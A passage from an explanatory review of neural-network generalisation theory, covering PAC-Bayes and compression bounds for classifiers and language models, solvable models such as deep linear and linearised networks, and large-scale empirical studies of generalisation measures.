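- The kl on the left compares two biased coins in the same way, one with probability R̂(Q) of heads and the other with probability R(Q). Since the right-hand side limits it, the two error rates cannot be far apart.

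A simpler but weaker version is R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / 2(n − 1) ], where KL(Q‖P) takes the place of ln|H| in the finite-class bound. If a network still fits its training data after small random changes to its weights, Q can be broad, which keeps KL(Q‖P) small.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with many more parameters than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and centred P on each network's random initial weights. Starting from the trained weights, they used gradient descent to find the Gaussian distribution Q that minimised the bound.

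| Hidden layers | Parameters | Test error, original network | Test error, random weights from Q | Bound, random weights from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| One of 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| Two of 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | vacuous |

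For the network in the first row, KL(Q‖P) is 5,144 and the right-hand side of the inequality is about 0.094. With an average training error of 2.8%, the inequality allows a population risk of at most 16.1%. The simpler version of the bound would give about 24%.

Guessing gets half the images wrong, so 16.1% is a meaningful guarantee, but it is nearly five times the measured error. The bound also rises with network size, while the original networks' test error falls slightly. Its best feature is that KL(Q‖P) separates a network that learned something from one that memorised noise. With random labels (last row) it was 201,131, about 39 times as large as with true labels. A measure of the whole class cannot separate the two networks, since both belong to it.

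### From file size to guarantee

Compression bounds use the same idea without random weights. Suppose a researcher fixes a code before seeing the data. It gives every function h a string of L(h) bits, and no string is the beginning of another. The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. For any such code, the values of 2^−L(h) add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality).
2. Give each function its own margin ε(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error of h falls more than ε(h) below its population risk with probability at most exp(−2nε(h)²).
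3. Choose ε(h) so that this probability equals δ·2^−L(h). By step 1, the chance that any function at all exceeds its margin is then at most δ.
4. Solving for ε(h) gives, for all functions at once,

gap ≤ √[ (L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a model that the code describes in 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, has L·ln 2 of about 5,545 and ln(1/δ) of about 3. Dividing their sum by 2n = 100,000 gives 0.0555, and taking the square root shows that the gap is at most about 0.24. For a model of 80,000 bits, the bound is about 0.74, and it reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits. To guarantee a gap below 0.1, the description would have to fit into about 1,440 bits, the size of 180 characters of plain text.

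A network with a million 32-bit parameters occupies 32 million bits, so it has to shrink more than 200-fold before the bound becomes informative. Compression is made easier because the code only has to describe what training added, and can leave out whatever the researcher fixed in advance, such as the architecture and the random initial weights. A researcher who tries several compression settings must also add a few bits to record which one they used.

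### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, but the bound requires one. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* therefore mixes the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, which gives every token at least a fixed minimum probability. Because tokens in a document depend on one another, the paper treats each document as a single example.

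There are far fewer documents than parameters, so the compression has to be drastic. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, with a method they call SubLoRA. It lets the weights move away from their random starting values only within a small random subspace of simple (low-rank) changes, so a short list of numbers describes the result. They then rounded these numbers coarsely and encoded them.

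The bound on the compressed model's loss was 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for uniform guessing over the vocabulary. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53, and its output was often ungrammatical. An ordinary GPT-2 small had a loss of 4.35, but its bound was 70.76 with rounding and encoding as the only compression.

Lotfi and colleagues got much further by counting tokens instead of documents. They used a theorem about martingales, sequences in which the expected next term, given everything so far, equals the current one. If each token's expected loss given the preceding text is subtracted from its actual loss, the running total of these differences is a martingale, even though the tokens are not independent. Counting tokens raised n to 9 billion for the OpenWebText dataset and 1.2 trillion for the Amber dataset. With so much data, they could simply round the weights of existing models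 to a few bits each.

| Model | Dataset | Bound on loss, bits per token | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | OpenWebText | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion, at 2 bits per weight | Amber | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion, at 2 bits per weight | Amber | 6.39 | 58.3% |

Lotfi and colleagues also computed this bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from the last few using a table of frequencies. The best Markov chain had a bound of 10.5 on OpenWebText, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2, so GPT-2's bound reflects more than knowledge of which words tend to follow which.

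The bigger LLaMA models have lower training loss, but their bounds are worse because their files are larger. At two bits per weight, the square-root term is about 0.06 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.20 for the 70-billion-parameter one, and the bound multiplies this term by the whole range of possible losses.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, reversed the trend. They studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. Let C be the size of the compressed model divided by the number of training tokens, both in natural units (1 bit is 0.693 nats), and let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Leaving out a negligible term, their bound is

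gap ≤ C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation loss

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, √(2C) is the price of mixing in uniform guesses, and the last term is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights. The largest term now grows with C instead of √C, which helps a great deal when C is small.

For a typical model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and three bits per weight, Finzi and colleagues put the four terms at about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, so the gap is at most about 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the loss on redrawn tokens is at most about 3.8 nats (5.5 bits), compared with 11 nats for guessing at random.

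They then evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models, after rounding the weights to four bits. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because rounding damaged it too much. Across the other models, the bound and the training loss improved together as model size increased. At a fixed number of bits per weight, C does not change with model size, so the bound improved because of lower training loss, less variable loss and less damage from rounding.

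Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, reduced C itself. Rounding the weights produces a file whose size grows with their number, however little the model has learned. Qiu and colleagues instead store instructions for retraining the model. A "student" model generates possible training texts from a known random seed, and a "teacher" model, which trains on real data, picks one. The student trains on that text, and the process repeats. The file records only the teacher's choices, and each choice takes few bits when the teacher and student already make similar predictions.

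For language models with 20 training tokens per parameter, the file takes about one bit per parameter. Going from four bits to one reduces the largest term in Finzi and colleagues' formula from about 1.5 nats to 0.4. The new bounds are lower than those from four-bit rounding, even if we generously assume that rounding doesn't make the model worse. The number of bits per parameter also falls as models grow, and larger models take fewer bits in total to reach a given loss. If both trends continue, the bound on the gap between training and test loss shrinks towards zero.

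These files are meant for measuring complexity and would make a poor storage format. Creating one in full can take prohibitively long, so Qiu and colleagues calculate its length without creating it.

### The objection that the guarantee covers a stand-in

A guarantee for a much worse copy of GPT-2 may not explain why GPT-2 itself generalises. This objection is strong against the SubLoRA result, where the copy's loss was more than twice the original's. It is weaker against models with rounded weights, because people use these models and they write good text. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee covers the student but not the teacher, although the student's loss is close to the teacher's.

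Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, extend the guarantee to the original network. If the original gets an input wrong, either the stand-in also gets it wrong or the two disagree. The original's population risk is therefore at most the stand-in's risk plus the rate of disagreement, which can be estimated from fresh inputs without labels. Suppose a stand-in has a proved risk of at most 20% and disagrees with the original on 3% of 10,000 fresh photographs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate of disagreement is below about 4.2%, so the original's risk is at most about 24.2%. Each of the two bounds has a small chance of failing. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and to two language models that sort product reviews, without altering the networks or their training.

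In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, no uniform convergence bound can extend the simplified classifier's good guarantee to the original classifier. Fresh inputs matter here because comparing the two classifiers on a sample of them would show that they almost always agree.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) applies a related method to language models. It replaces the model with a stand-in built from a limited pool of P sparse concepts, and the main term in its bound grows with P. To make the bound apply to the original model, it adds an estimate of how much loss the substitution causes.

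A test set certifies a network's error better and more directly than these methods do. If the same 10,000 photographs were labelled, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the original network's risk to 1.2 percentage points above its test error, without a stand-in or compression. If proved bounds are worth having, it is because they might explain generalisation.

### Whether compressibility explains generalisation

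In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) examined a compression bound for image classifiers that was among the tightest known, looking separately at its two parts, the compressed network's training error and a complexity term, KL(Q‖P). The training error was large, and it rose towards the compressed network's test error as the training set grew. The complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. The bound was therefore close to the test error mainly because compression had worsened the fit to the training data. Zhang and Louis conclude that such a bound reflects the quality of the compression scheme more than the reason the original network generalises.

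This is a good criticism of codes whose length the researcher largely sets in advance. It applies less to Qiu and colleagues' code, because its length depends on what the model learns. A model trained on random strings has a short file, since there is nothing in them to learn. Models trained on images have longer files, and models trained on text have the longest. When a model trains repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the file grows faster than the training loss falls, and the bound is lowest after about one pass. The bound therefore predicts overfitting from repeated data, which a count of weights cannot do.

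*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives a similar measure for image classifiers. It sums the loss on each batch of data when the network first processes it, then subtracts the final training loss. The result correlates above 0.9 with the measured generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the paper's guarantee covers only a finite test set fixed in advance.

The second objection is that even a perfect compression bound does not explain why training finds compressible networks. Defenders of these bounds, Wilson among them, can answer that compressibility is the explanation. There are too few one-kilobyte descriptions for any of them to get 50,000 labels right by luck. This reasoning holds for any learning method, and it accounts for the difference between true and random labels. On this view, why the description is short is a further question, about optimisation and the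 world that produced the data.

This answer correctly explains why a network with a short description has a small gap between training and test error. Why trained networks have short descriptions is more mysterious, and nobody can yet derive the length of the description from the architecture and the data. Finzi and colleagues infer low complexity from the shape of the training curve, but acknowledge that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

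Qiu and colleagues find that larger models have shorter files at a given loss because they learn more from each example, which leaves the teacher with less to correct. This leaves open why larger models learn more from each example, which only a theory of training could explain. Qiu and colleagues also note that part of the advantage comes from the extra computation needed to decode a larger model. More generally, Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case.

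### Test data from a different distribution

Every guarantee so far is about new data from the same source as the training data. Suppose that training data come from a distribution D and later data from D′. Let TV(D, D′) be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any event. Making an error is such an event, so

risk on D′ ≤ risk on D + TV(D, D′)

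If a tenth of later inputs are of a kind that D never produces and the rest still come from D, the distance is 0.1. The bound for the one-kilobyte model then rises from 0.24 above its training error to 0.34 above it. More training data would reduce the 0.24 but not the 0.1. In practice the distance is often unknown. It can be close to 1 even for two sets of photographs that look alike to people, for instance if each camera leaves its own faint pattern of noise, and the bound is then vacuous again.

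A low average risk does not rule out a large failure after the input distribution shifts. A network with a population risk of 1% might make all its errors on one kind of input that makes up 1% of the training distribution. If that kind later makes up half of the inputs, the error rate is 50%. Ruling this out requires an assumption about the shift. If no input is more than k times as likely under the new distribution D′ as under the training distribution D, the risk can grow at most k-fold. In this example, k is 50.

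The problem arises for language models even without a shift. Lotfi and colleagues' theorem bounds the average loss if someone redrew the next token after each context in the dataset used to compute the bound. A new prompt is a new context, so the theorem does not apply to it. They reply that the quantity they bound still has practical meaning. Using LLaMA2-7B to redraw the tokens, they found a 97.9% correlation between this quantity and the average accuracy of GPT-2 models of different sizes on other tasks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because larger GPT-2 models are better at nearly everything, so almost any measure of quality would correlate with their accuracy.

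Finzi and colleagues add that a bound on next-token loss for natural text may matter less than a bound on the quality of the text a model generates. When generating, a model predicts each token from a context that includes its own earlier output, which can drift away from any text it trained on.

With Bazinet and colleagues' method, unlabelled inputs from D′ are enough to measure how often the original network and its stand-in disagree on D′. But the stand-in's guarantee still holds only for D, and extending it to D′ requires either labels from D′ or an assumption about how the two distributions are related.

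## Networks simple enough to solve exactly

Compression bounds do not explain why training finds compressible networks. Theorists can solve the equations of training for a few simplified networks and calculate what training will find, but each simplification removes a feature of real networks.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers with no nonlinear operation between them. With two layers, its output for an input x is W₂W₁x. The product W₂W₁ is itself a single matrix, so the second layer does not let the network compute anything new, but it does change how the network learns. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes deep linear networks as a tractable model of the effect of depth specifically.

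Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the two-layer case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They split the relationship between inputs and outputs in the training data into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together. In a list of living things and their properties, one mode might pair the difference between animals and plants with properties such as moving and having roots.

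Let a be the weight from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to its output pattern. The network has learned the mode when ab = s. With very small steps, gradient descent on the squared error gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is 1 divided by the step size. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so if both start near zero, both barely move at first. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

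τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

From a small starting value u₀, the product grows exponentially and then levels off at s. It reaches half of s at time

(τ/2s)·ln(s/u₀ − 1)

The table below gives the half-learning times for τ = 1. Its last column is for a one-layer linear network that starts from zero, where τ dw/dt = s − w.

| Strength of mode | Two layers, u₀ = 0.001 | Two layers, u₀ = 0.000001 | One layer |
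|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 6.91 | 0.69 |

At time 0.69, a two-layer network with u₀ = 0.001 has learned 99% of the strong mode but only 0.4% of the weak one. A one-layer network learns both at the same pace. The second layer therefore makes the network learn strong modes first, and smaller starting weights increase the separation.

This suggests where a bias towards simple functions might come from. Partway through training, the network contains only the strongest modes, and a few modes take far fewer numbers to describe than a full table of weights. Ten modes of a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns take about 20,000 numbers instead of a million. Simon and colleagues report that many later analyses found the same bias, and that greater depth and weight decay strengthen it. They also report that nonlinear networks, too, often learn simpler functions first.

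But a simple function in this sense is one built from a few strong correlations. Learning it first helps generalisation if the noise is mostly in the weak modes. If a misleading correlation is stronger than the real pattern, the network learns the misleading one first.

The solution also holds only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the modes so that the modes do not interfere with each other. Saxe and colleagues checked how much this alignment matters by simulating networks with small random starting weights on 32 items, whose 1,000 properties came from a branching family tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both a linear network and one with a nonlinear operation, though they warned that the nonlinear result probably depends on the problem.

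*Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022) gives an exact solution for linear networks of any depth and width. The main remaining restriction is that these networks can compute only linear functions, which are poor at tasks such as recognising photographs.

### Linearising in the parameters

A second simplification keeps the nonlinear operations and makes the output linear in the parameters instead. If θ₀ is the list of starting parameters, the linearised network is

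f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f lists how much the output changes with each parameter. This is a good approximation as long as the parameters stay close to where they started.

Suppose the network's prediction for a training input x′ is too high by r. A gradient step on the squared error changes the parameters by −ηr∇f(x′), which changes the prediction for another input x by −ηr times

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

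The function K, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much training on one input changes the prediction for another. In the linearised network K never changes, so training becomes a form of linear regression, and its result has an exact formula.

The kernel also makes it possible to predict test error. It splits functions of the input into patterns, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that determines how fast the network learns it. These eigenvalues depend only on the architecture, the starting parameters and the distribution of inputs. If training fits n examples exactly, the network learns approximately a fraction

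Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

of pattern i, where κ is the number that makes all the fractions add up to n. The expected squared error on a new example is then approximately

n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) × [Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²]

where vᵢ is the size of pattern i in the true function and σ² is the variance of the noise. If all the eigenvalues are equal, this reduces to the formula for overparameterised linear regression given earlier, with the unavoidable noise added.

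For example, suppose a kernel has ten smooth patterns with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 more irregular ones with eigenvalue 0.001. With 100 training examples, κ is about 0.0101, so the network learns 99% of each smooth pattern but only 9% of each irregular one. Without noise, the test error is about 0.0001 if the true function is a single smooth pattern of size 1, and about 1.01 if it is a single irregular pattern of the same size, which is slightly worse than always predicting zero.

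Researchers can calculate the inductive bias of these networks. Given the architecture and a description of the inputs, they can predict before training which functions a network will learn from a given amount of data. According to Simon and colleagues, these predictions closely match experiments and, on realistic data, explain why linearised networks tend to learn simple functions. The same theory reproduces double descent.

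### Lazy and rich training

Whether a real network behaves like its linearised version depends largely on the scale of its output. One example is a model with a single parameter w and output α(w² − 1), which starts at w = 1 and has to learn the output 1. If α = 30, w only has to move to 1.017 and the kernel changes by about 3%, so the linear approximation remains accurate throughout training. If α = 0.1, w has to move to 3.32 and the kernel grows elevenfold, so the approximation fails.

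Theorists call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows both in a network with 200 hidden ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network learns to imitate a smaller one with three such units. In the rich case, with an output multiplier of 0.1, the hidden units' weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. In the lazy case, with a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

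The same choice arises when a network becomes very wide. With n hidden units, the output is a sum of n terms. At random starting weights these partly cancel, so the sum grows like √n, and dividing by √n keeps the output at a moderate size. During training, however, the terms can all shift in the same direction, and the shifts add up in proportion to n. Each term therefore only has to shift by about 1/√n to change the output by 1, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units. As the width goes to infinity, the shift goes to zero and training becomes lazy.

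Dividing by n instead of √n makes training rich. Each unit then has to shift by about 1 to change the output by 1, however wide the network is. The output of an infinitely wide network starts at zero but can still grow during training.

The lazy limit cannot account for learned features, because hidden activations do not change during training in that limit. Researchers disagree about what a feature is, but a network that has learned one must respond differently to some inputs than it did at the start. For example, the rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a modular-addition network formed during training. According to Zhao, a theorem about lazy training may explain why training converges without explaining feature learning.

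Lazy training can also need far too much data. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, and the target is a cubic function of the input's position along one unknown direction. The kernel of a very wide, fully connected network treats all directions alike, so it gives all 171,600 independent cubic patterns the same eigenvalue and learns the same fraction of each. These fractions cannot add up to more than the number of training examples, so learning 90% of the target pattern takes at least 154,000 examples. A rich network can turn its weights towards the relevant direction, and Simon and colleagues cite proofs that such networks need fewer examples than kernel methods on these tasks.

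The linearised theory may still suit some practical cases. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which starts from trained weights, is close to linear.

### The rich limit and learning rates

Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, extends the rich limit to networks of any depth. It specifies how each layer's starting weights and learning rate (the step size) should change with width so that every layer's features keep changing during training without exploding. The underlying analysis shows that any scaling that avoids both trivial and exploding behaviour leads to either a lazy or a rich limit.

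Under the standard parameterisation, the best learning rate falls as a model gets wider, so engineers cannot reuse a small model's best value for a larger one. Simon and colleagues show results for transformers of several widths trained on Wikipedia text, in which the best learning rate stayed nearly constant with μP. An engineer using μP can therefore search for a good learning rate on small models, which take less compute to train, and use it for a large one.

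Learning-rate transfer is good evidence that the rich limit describes something about real networks, because the theory specified the scaling in advance and the experiment could have failed. The evidence is narrow, though. The theory predicts that the best learning rate should stabilise as width increases, but not what that rate is or what test error the large model will reach.

Even for learning rates, the theory does not fully explain why transfer works. It describes the limit of infinite width, but transfer is useful only if the best rate has already settled at widths engineers can train in practice. The width of a real network is also much smaller than the size of its dataset. Simon and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that, under μP, a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and approximately determine the best rate.

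Infinite depth is less well understood. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running total, and theorists have to shrink these contributions as they add layers, which they can do by dividing each one by the depth or by its square root. In transformers, the two choices lead to qualitatively different solutions, and it is not yet clear which limit is more important.

### The discretisation hypothesis

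Results about infinite networks matter in practice only if finite networks resemble them. Simon and colleagues use the term "discretisation hypothesis" for the belief that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, much as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere with a grid. A finer grid reduces the error but requires more computation. Likewise, if the hypothesis is right, making a network finite usually worsens its performance but saves data, memory and computation.

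Nobody has proved the hypothesis or stated it precisely. Simon and colleagues say it would be false if finite size had a general benefit that could not be achieved any other way.

To refute the hypothesis, a researcher would have to find a small network that predicts better than a large one, and then rule out every remedy, such as regularisation or early stopping, that might let the large network do as well. In double descent, for example, regularisation can remove the peak at which a larger model does worse.

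The hypothesis also needs to specify which infinite network it means, because a wide network might be close to the rich limit and far from the lazy one. The limit can also depend on what else grows with the network, such as the dataset. If the dataset stays fixed, an infinitely large model can fit all the data perfectly, so this limit cannot describe how test error improves as models and datasets grow together. Theorists study that case by letting both go to infinity at a fixed ratio. Until someone specifies which limit applies to which networks, a failed prediction might show only that the wrong limit was chosen.

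### Two general theories from 2026

Two theories published in 2026 are meant to cover ordinary networks without taking a limit. Litman and Guo start from the tangent kernel but let it change during training. They derive the signal channel and reservoir, described earlier, by adding up the kernel's effects over the whole run.

Their basic results assume very small gradient steps, a loss that is convex in the network's outputs, and outputs that vary smoothly with the parameters. Strictly, the last condition excludes ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. They make no assumption about the data at this stage. Their central claim about rich training concerns squared loss:

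change in predictions on new inputs = A × change in predictions on training inputs

where A is a matrix. If the kernel is constant, A is the matrix from ordinary kernel regression, but the equation holds however much the kernel changes. Litman and Guo tested it on a network whose kernel at one point differed from its starting value by 4.8 times that value's size. The predicted changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones and a relative error of 16.5%. The theorem is exact for infinitely small steps, so the remaining error presumably comes from finite steps and numerical approximation.

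This applies beyond lazy training, but it can't be used to predict the network's outputs before training, because calculating A requires the gradients for the new inputs throughout training. By then, one can simply run the trained network on those inputs. The lazy theory's matrix can be calculated from the starting network.

Litman and Guo prove that the training examples do not determine a network's predictions on other inputs. To any network, they add a term that depends on the parameters and is zero at every training input but not at some new input. This leaves the gradients at the training inputs unchanged, so training proceeds identically, but the two networks make different predictions for the new input.

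They assume that the output varies smoothly with the input, to rule out such cases. If the data have d underlying dimensions and the output has m derivatives, one of their error bounds shrinks as n^−(m/d − 1/2), where n is the number of data points, ignoring any change in the smoothness itself. With d = 20 and m = 11, a million times as much data only halves the bound. They acknowledge that this result is most informative for low-dimensional data.

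The more practical part of the theory is the change to Adam described earlier. Computing a step from most of a batch and testing it on the remaining examples gives an estimate of how much the step lowers population risk. In its simplest form, the resulting rule updates a parameter only if the square of its average gradient exceeds the gradient's variance divided by b − 1, where b is the batch size.

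Besides speeding up grokking, the rule cut the steps needed to solve a physics equation from noisy data by a factor of 2.4 compared with the best-tuned standard method. When a small language model was trained on human preferences, 30% of which had been deliberately reversed, the rule raised its accuracy from 56.6% to 64.1%. But the rule's success is weak evidence for the rest of the theory, because holding out part of a batch is a form of cross-validation, which makes sense with or without a signal channel. Also, the estimate is unbiased only when the network has not seen the batch before, and the grokking runs reuse their examples many times.

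In *Conjugate Learning Theory*, Qi (2026) instead assumes that the set of possible inputs is finite and that the labels for each input follow a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution and the distribution over classes in a classification task. Qi also assumes that the loss comes from a matching family that includes squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

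Qi's central claim about training involves a "structure matrix" A, defined for each input as JJᵀ, where J lists how each output changes with each parameter. If p is the prediction and y is the label, the gradient of the loss is Jᵀ(p − y). Its squared length is therefore (p − y)ᵀA(p − y), which gives

‖gradient‖²/λmax ≤ ‖p − y‖² ≤ ‖gradient‖²/λmin

where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of A. If λmin stays well above zero, shrinking the gradients for the individual examples forces the training error down. Qi offers this as the reason that gradient descent can fit the training data without getting stuck.

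Qi tested the claim on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and subsets of 16 images. The inequality held throughout, as algebra guarantees. The small subsets were more informative, because there the error closely followed the size of the gradients once the eigenvalues had settled, which supports the account of training. But the structure matrix is the tangent kernel of an input with itself, so it contains no information about how training on one image affects the prediction for another.

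For generalisation, Qi proves that if population risk is at least as high as training risk,

gap ≤ γ − (uncertainty in the training labels) − (label information lost by the network)

where γ is the largest loss the network could have on any input with any label. If a network classifies cleanly labelled training data perfectly, the last two terms are zero. With ten classes, at least one class always gets a probability of 10% or less, so under cross-entropy γ is at least ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. This is the loss from guessing, so the bound is vacuous for every such network.

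A second bound, for independent examples, limits the probability of a large gap. It gets tighter with more data but looser as the number of different outputs the network can produce over all possible inputs grows. With 50,000 examples, ten classes and a network that gives some label a probability of one in a million, the limit on the probability of a gap above 1 nat would be about 9.5 times the factor for how spread out the data are, even if the network could produce only 1,000 different outputs. That factor is close to 1 for varied data, so the limit would be well above 1 and would rule nothing out. Qi's stated experimental aims concern training and do not include testing either bound.

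Both theories cover many more networks than the solvable models do, because they rely on measurements for the hardest quantities. Litman and Guo take the kernel's path from the training run, and Qi takes the eigenvalues and the largest loss from the network, whereas in the solvable models such quantities are calculated from the assumptions. As explanations of generalisation, the new theories are therefore broader but predict less, and Qi's has so far contributed more to understanding training.

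### Depth, nonlinearity and realistic data

*Neural networks* (2023), a review of the theory, describes the ideal as an exact solution for training and generalisation error at every moment of training, for networks of any depth and data of any structure. The solvable models each achieve part of this:

| Model | More than one hidden layer | Nonlinear in the input | Learns features | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
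| Deep linear network | yes | no | yes | usually uncorrelated inputs |
| Linearised network | yes | yes | no | realistic, through the measured kernel |
| Solvable nonlinear networks | usually no | yes | yes | usually Gaussian inputs or a special task |

The last row covers several models. In some, the answer depends on only a few directions in Gaussian inputs. In others, the hidden units square their input, or the task is modular arithmetic. Simon and colleagues conclude that each model captures part of nonlinear learning and that no unified framework has emerged.

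Theorists can therefore calculate how depth affects the order of learning, how architecture determines inductive bias when features are fixed, and how a shallow network finds the relevant directions in artificial data. They cannot yet do all three for one deep, nonlinear network that learns its features from photographs or text.

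## Measurements across many trained networks

When theorists cannot solve the equations of training, they can train thousands of networks and look for regularities. A quantity measured on the trained network without test data would be a strong clue to what controls the generalisation gap if it rose and fell with the gap in every setting. Many candidates come from proved bounds, because a bound that is vacuous as a guarantee might still rank networks correctly by their generalisation gap.

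### Searching for a measure that predicts the gap

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, varied seven training choices: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. Three settings of each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. With repeats and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they trained more than 10,000 networks and compared over 40 generalisation measures. They stopped each run when its training loss reached about 0.01. Had they instead stopped after a fixed number of passes through the data, some networks would have fitted better than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalisation gap.

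The first score is Kendall's τ. It adds 1 for each pair of networks in which the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap, subtracts 1 for each pair in the reverse order, and divides by the number of pairs. A perfect measure scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0. The second score, Ψ, compares only networks that differ in a single training choice, then averages over the seven choices. A measure that tracked a network's depth but was otherwise random would get a respectable τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

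| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness: how easily a worst-case change to the weights, relative to their size, damages the fit | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm: combines the products of weights along every route from input to output | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
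| Spectral bound: multiplies the most that each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| For comparison: the true gap plus random noise of about two percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Sharpness did best, and on Ψ it even beat the noisy copy of the true gap. Still, with a Ψ of 0.516, it got roughly a quarter of the comparisons wrong. The spectral bound did worst, and worse than chance, since networks with a higher bound usually had a smaller gap.

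Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) scored 24 measures by their worst case, because an average can hide settings in which a measure always fails. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and made about 1.6 million comparisons. Each test changed one thing (learning rate, width, depth, dataset or amount of training data) and used ten random seeds for each of the two settings, giving 100 pairs of networks. They ignored differences in the generalisation gap too small to distinguish from noise. Every measure ranked all the pairs wrongly in at least one test.

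With so many tests, a measure can easily fail one completely, so the pattern of failures is more informative than the headline result. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but some products of weight norms rose with more data in small networks, such as those with two layers of width 8. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One flatness measure derived from PAC-Bayes bounds did well when networks went from three layers to four but failed completely when they went from four to five. Most of its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. The effect of width was hard to study because only 328 of 4,000 tests showed a change in the generalisation gap larger than the noise.

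Zhang and Louis made the path norm fail as a predictor of test error by changing training settings that barely affected the error itself. They trained ResNet-50, an image network, on between 100 and 50,000 small pictures of clothing. With gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, the path norm was near 0.1 and followed no steady trend. When they reduced Adam's learning rate to 0.001, the path norm started above 100,000 again and fell by four orders of magnitude. In another experiment, whether the path norm rose or fell as they corrupted more labels depended on a tenfold change in the learning rate.

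One study scored generalisation measures by how much they vary between networks with almost equal test error. It used 1,344 training runs, covering two datasets, three architectures, 28 combinations of learning rate, optimiser and stopping rule, and eight seeds. Products of norms across layers were the least stable. Stability is necessary for a good measure but far from sufficient, since the number of parameters was perfectly stable only because it cannot change within an architecture.

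Zhang and Louis prefer a measure based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. Scrambling the pixels of every handwritten digit in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network. Its test error stayed at about 3%, and the bound based on this probability stayed at 14.2%. Scrambling each image differently destroyed the pattern, and the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%. The bound also ranks datasets by difficulty, which a standard PAC-Bayes measure failed to do. But they calculate the probability with an infinite-width approximation that leaves out feature learning, and the result is the same for every optimiser. The bound can therefore help explain why digits are easier than photographs, but not why one way of training on photographs works better than another.

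### Why a correlation with flatness does not establish a cause

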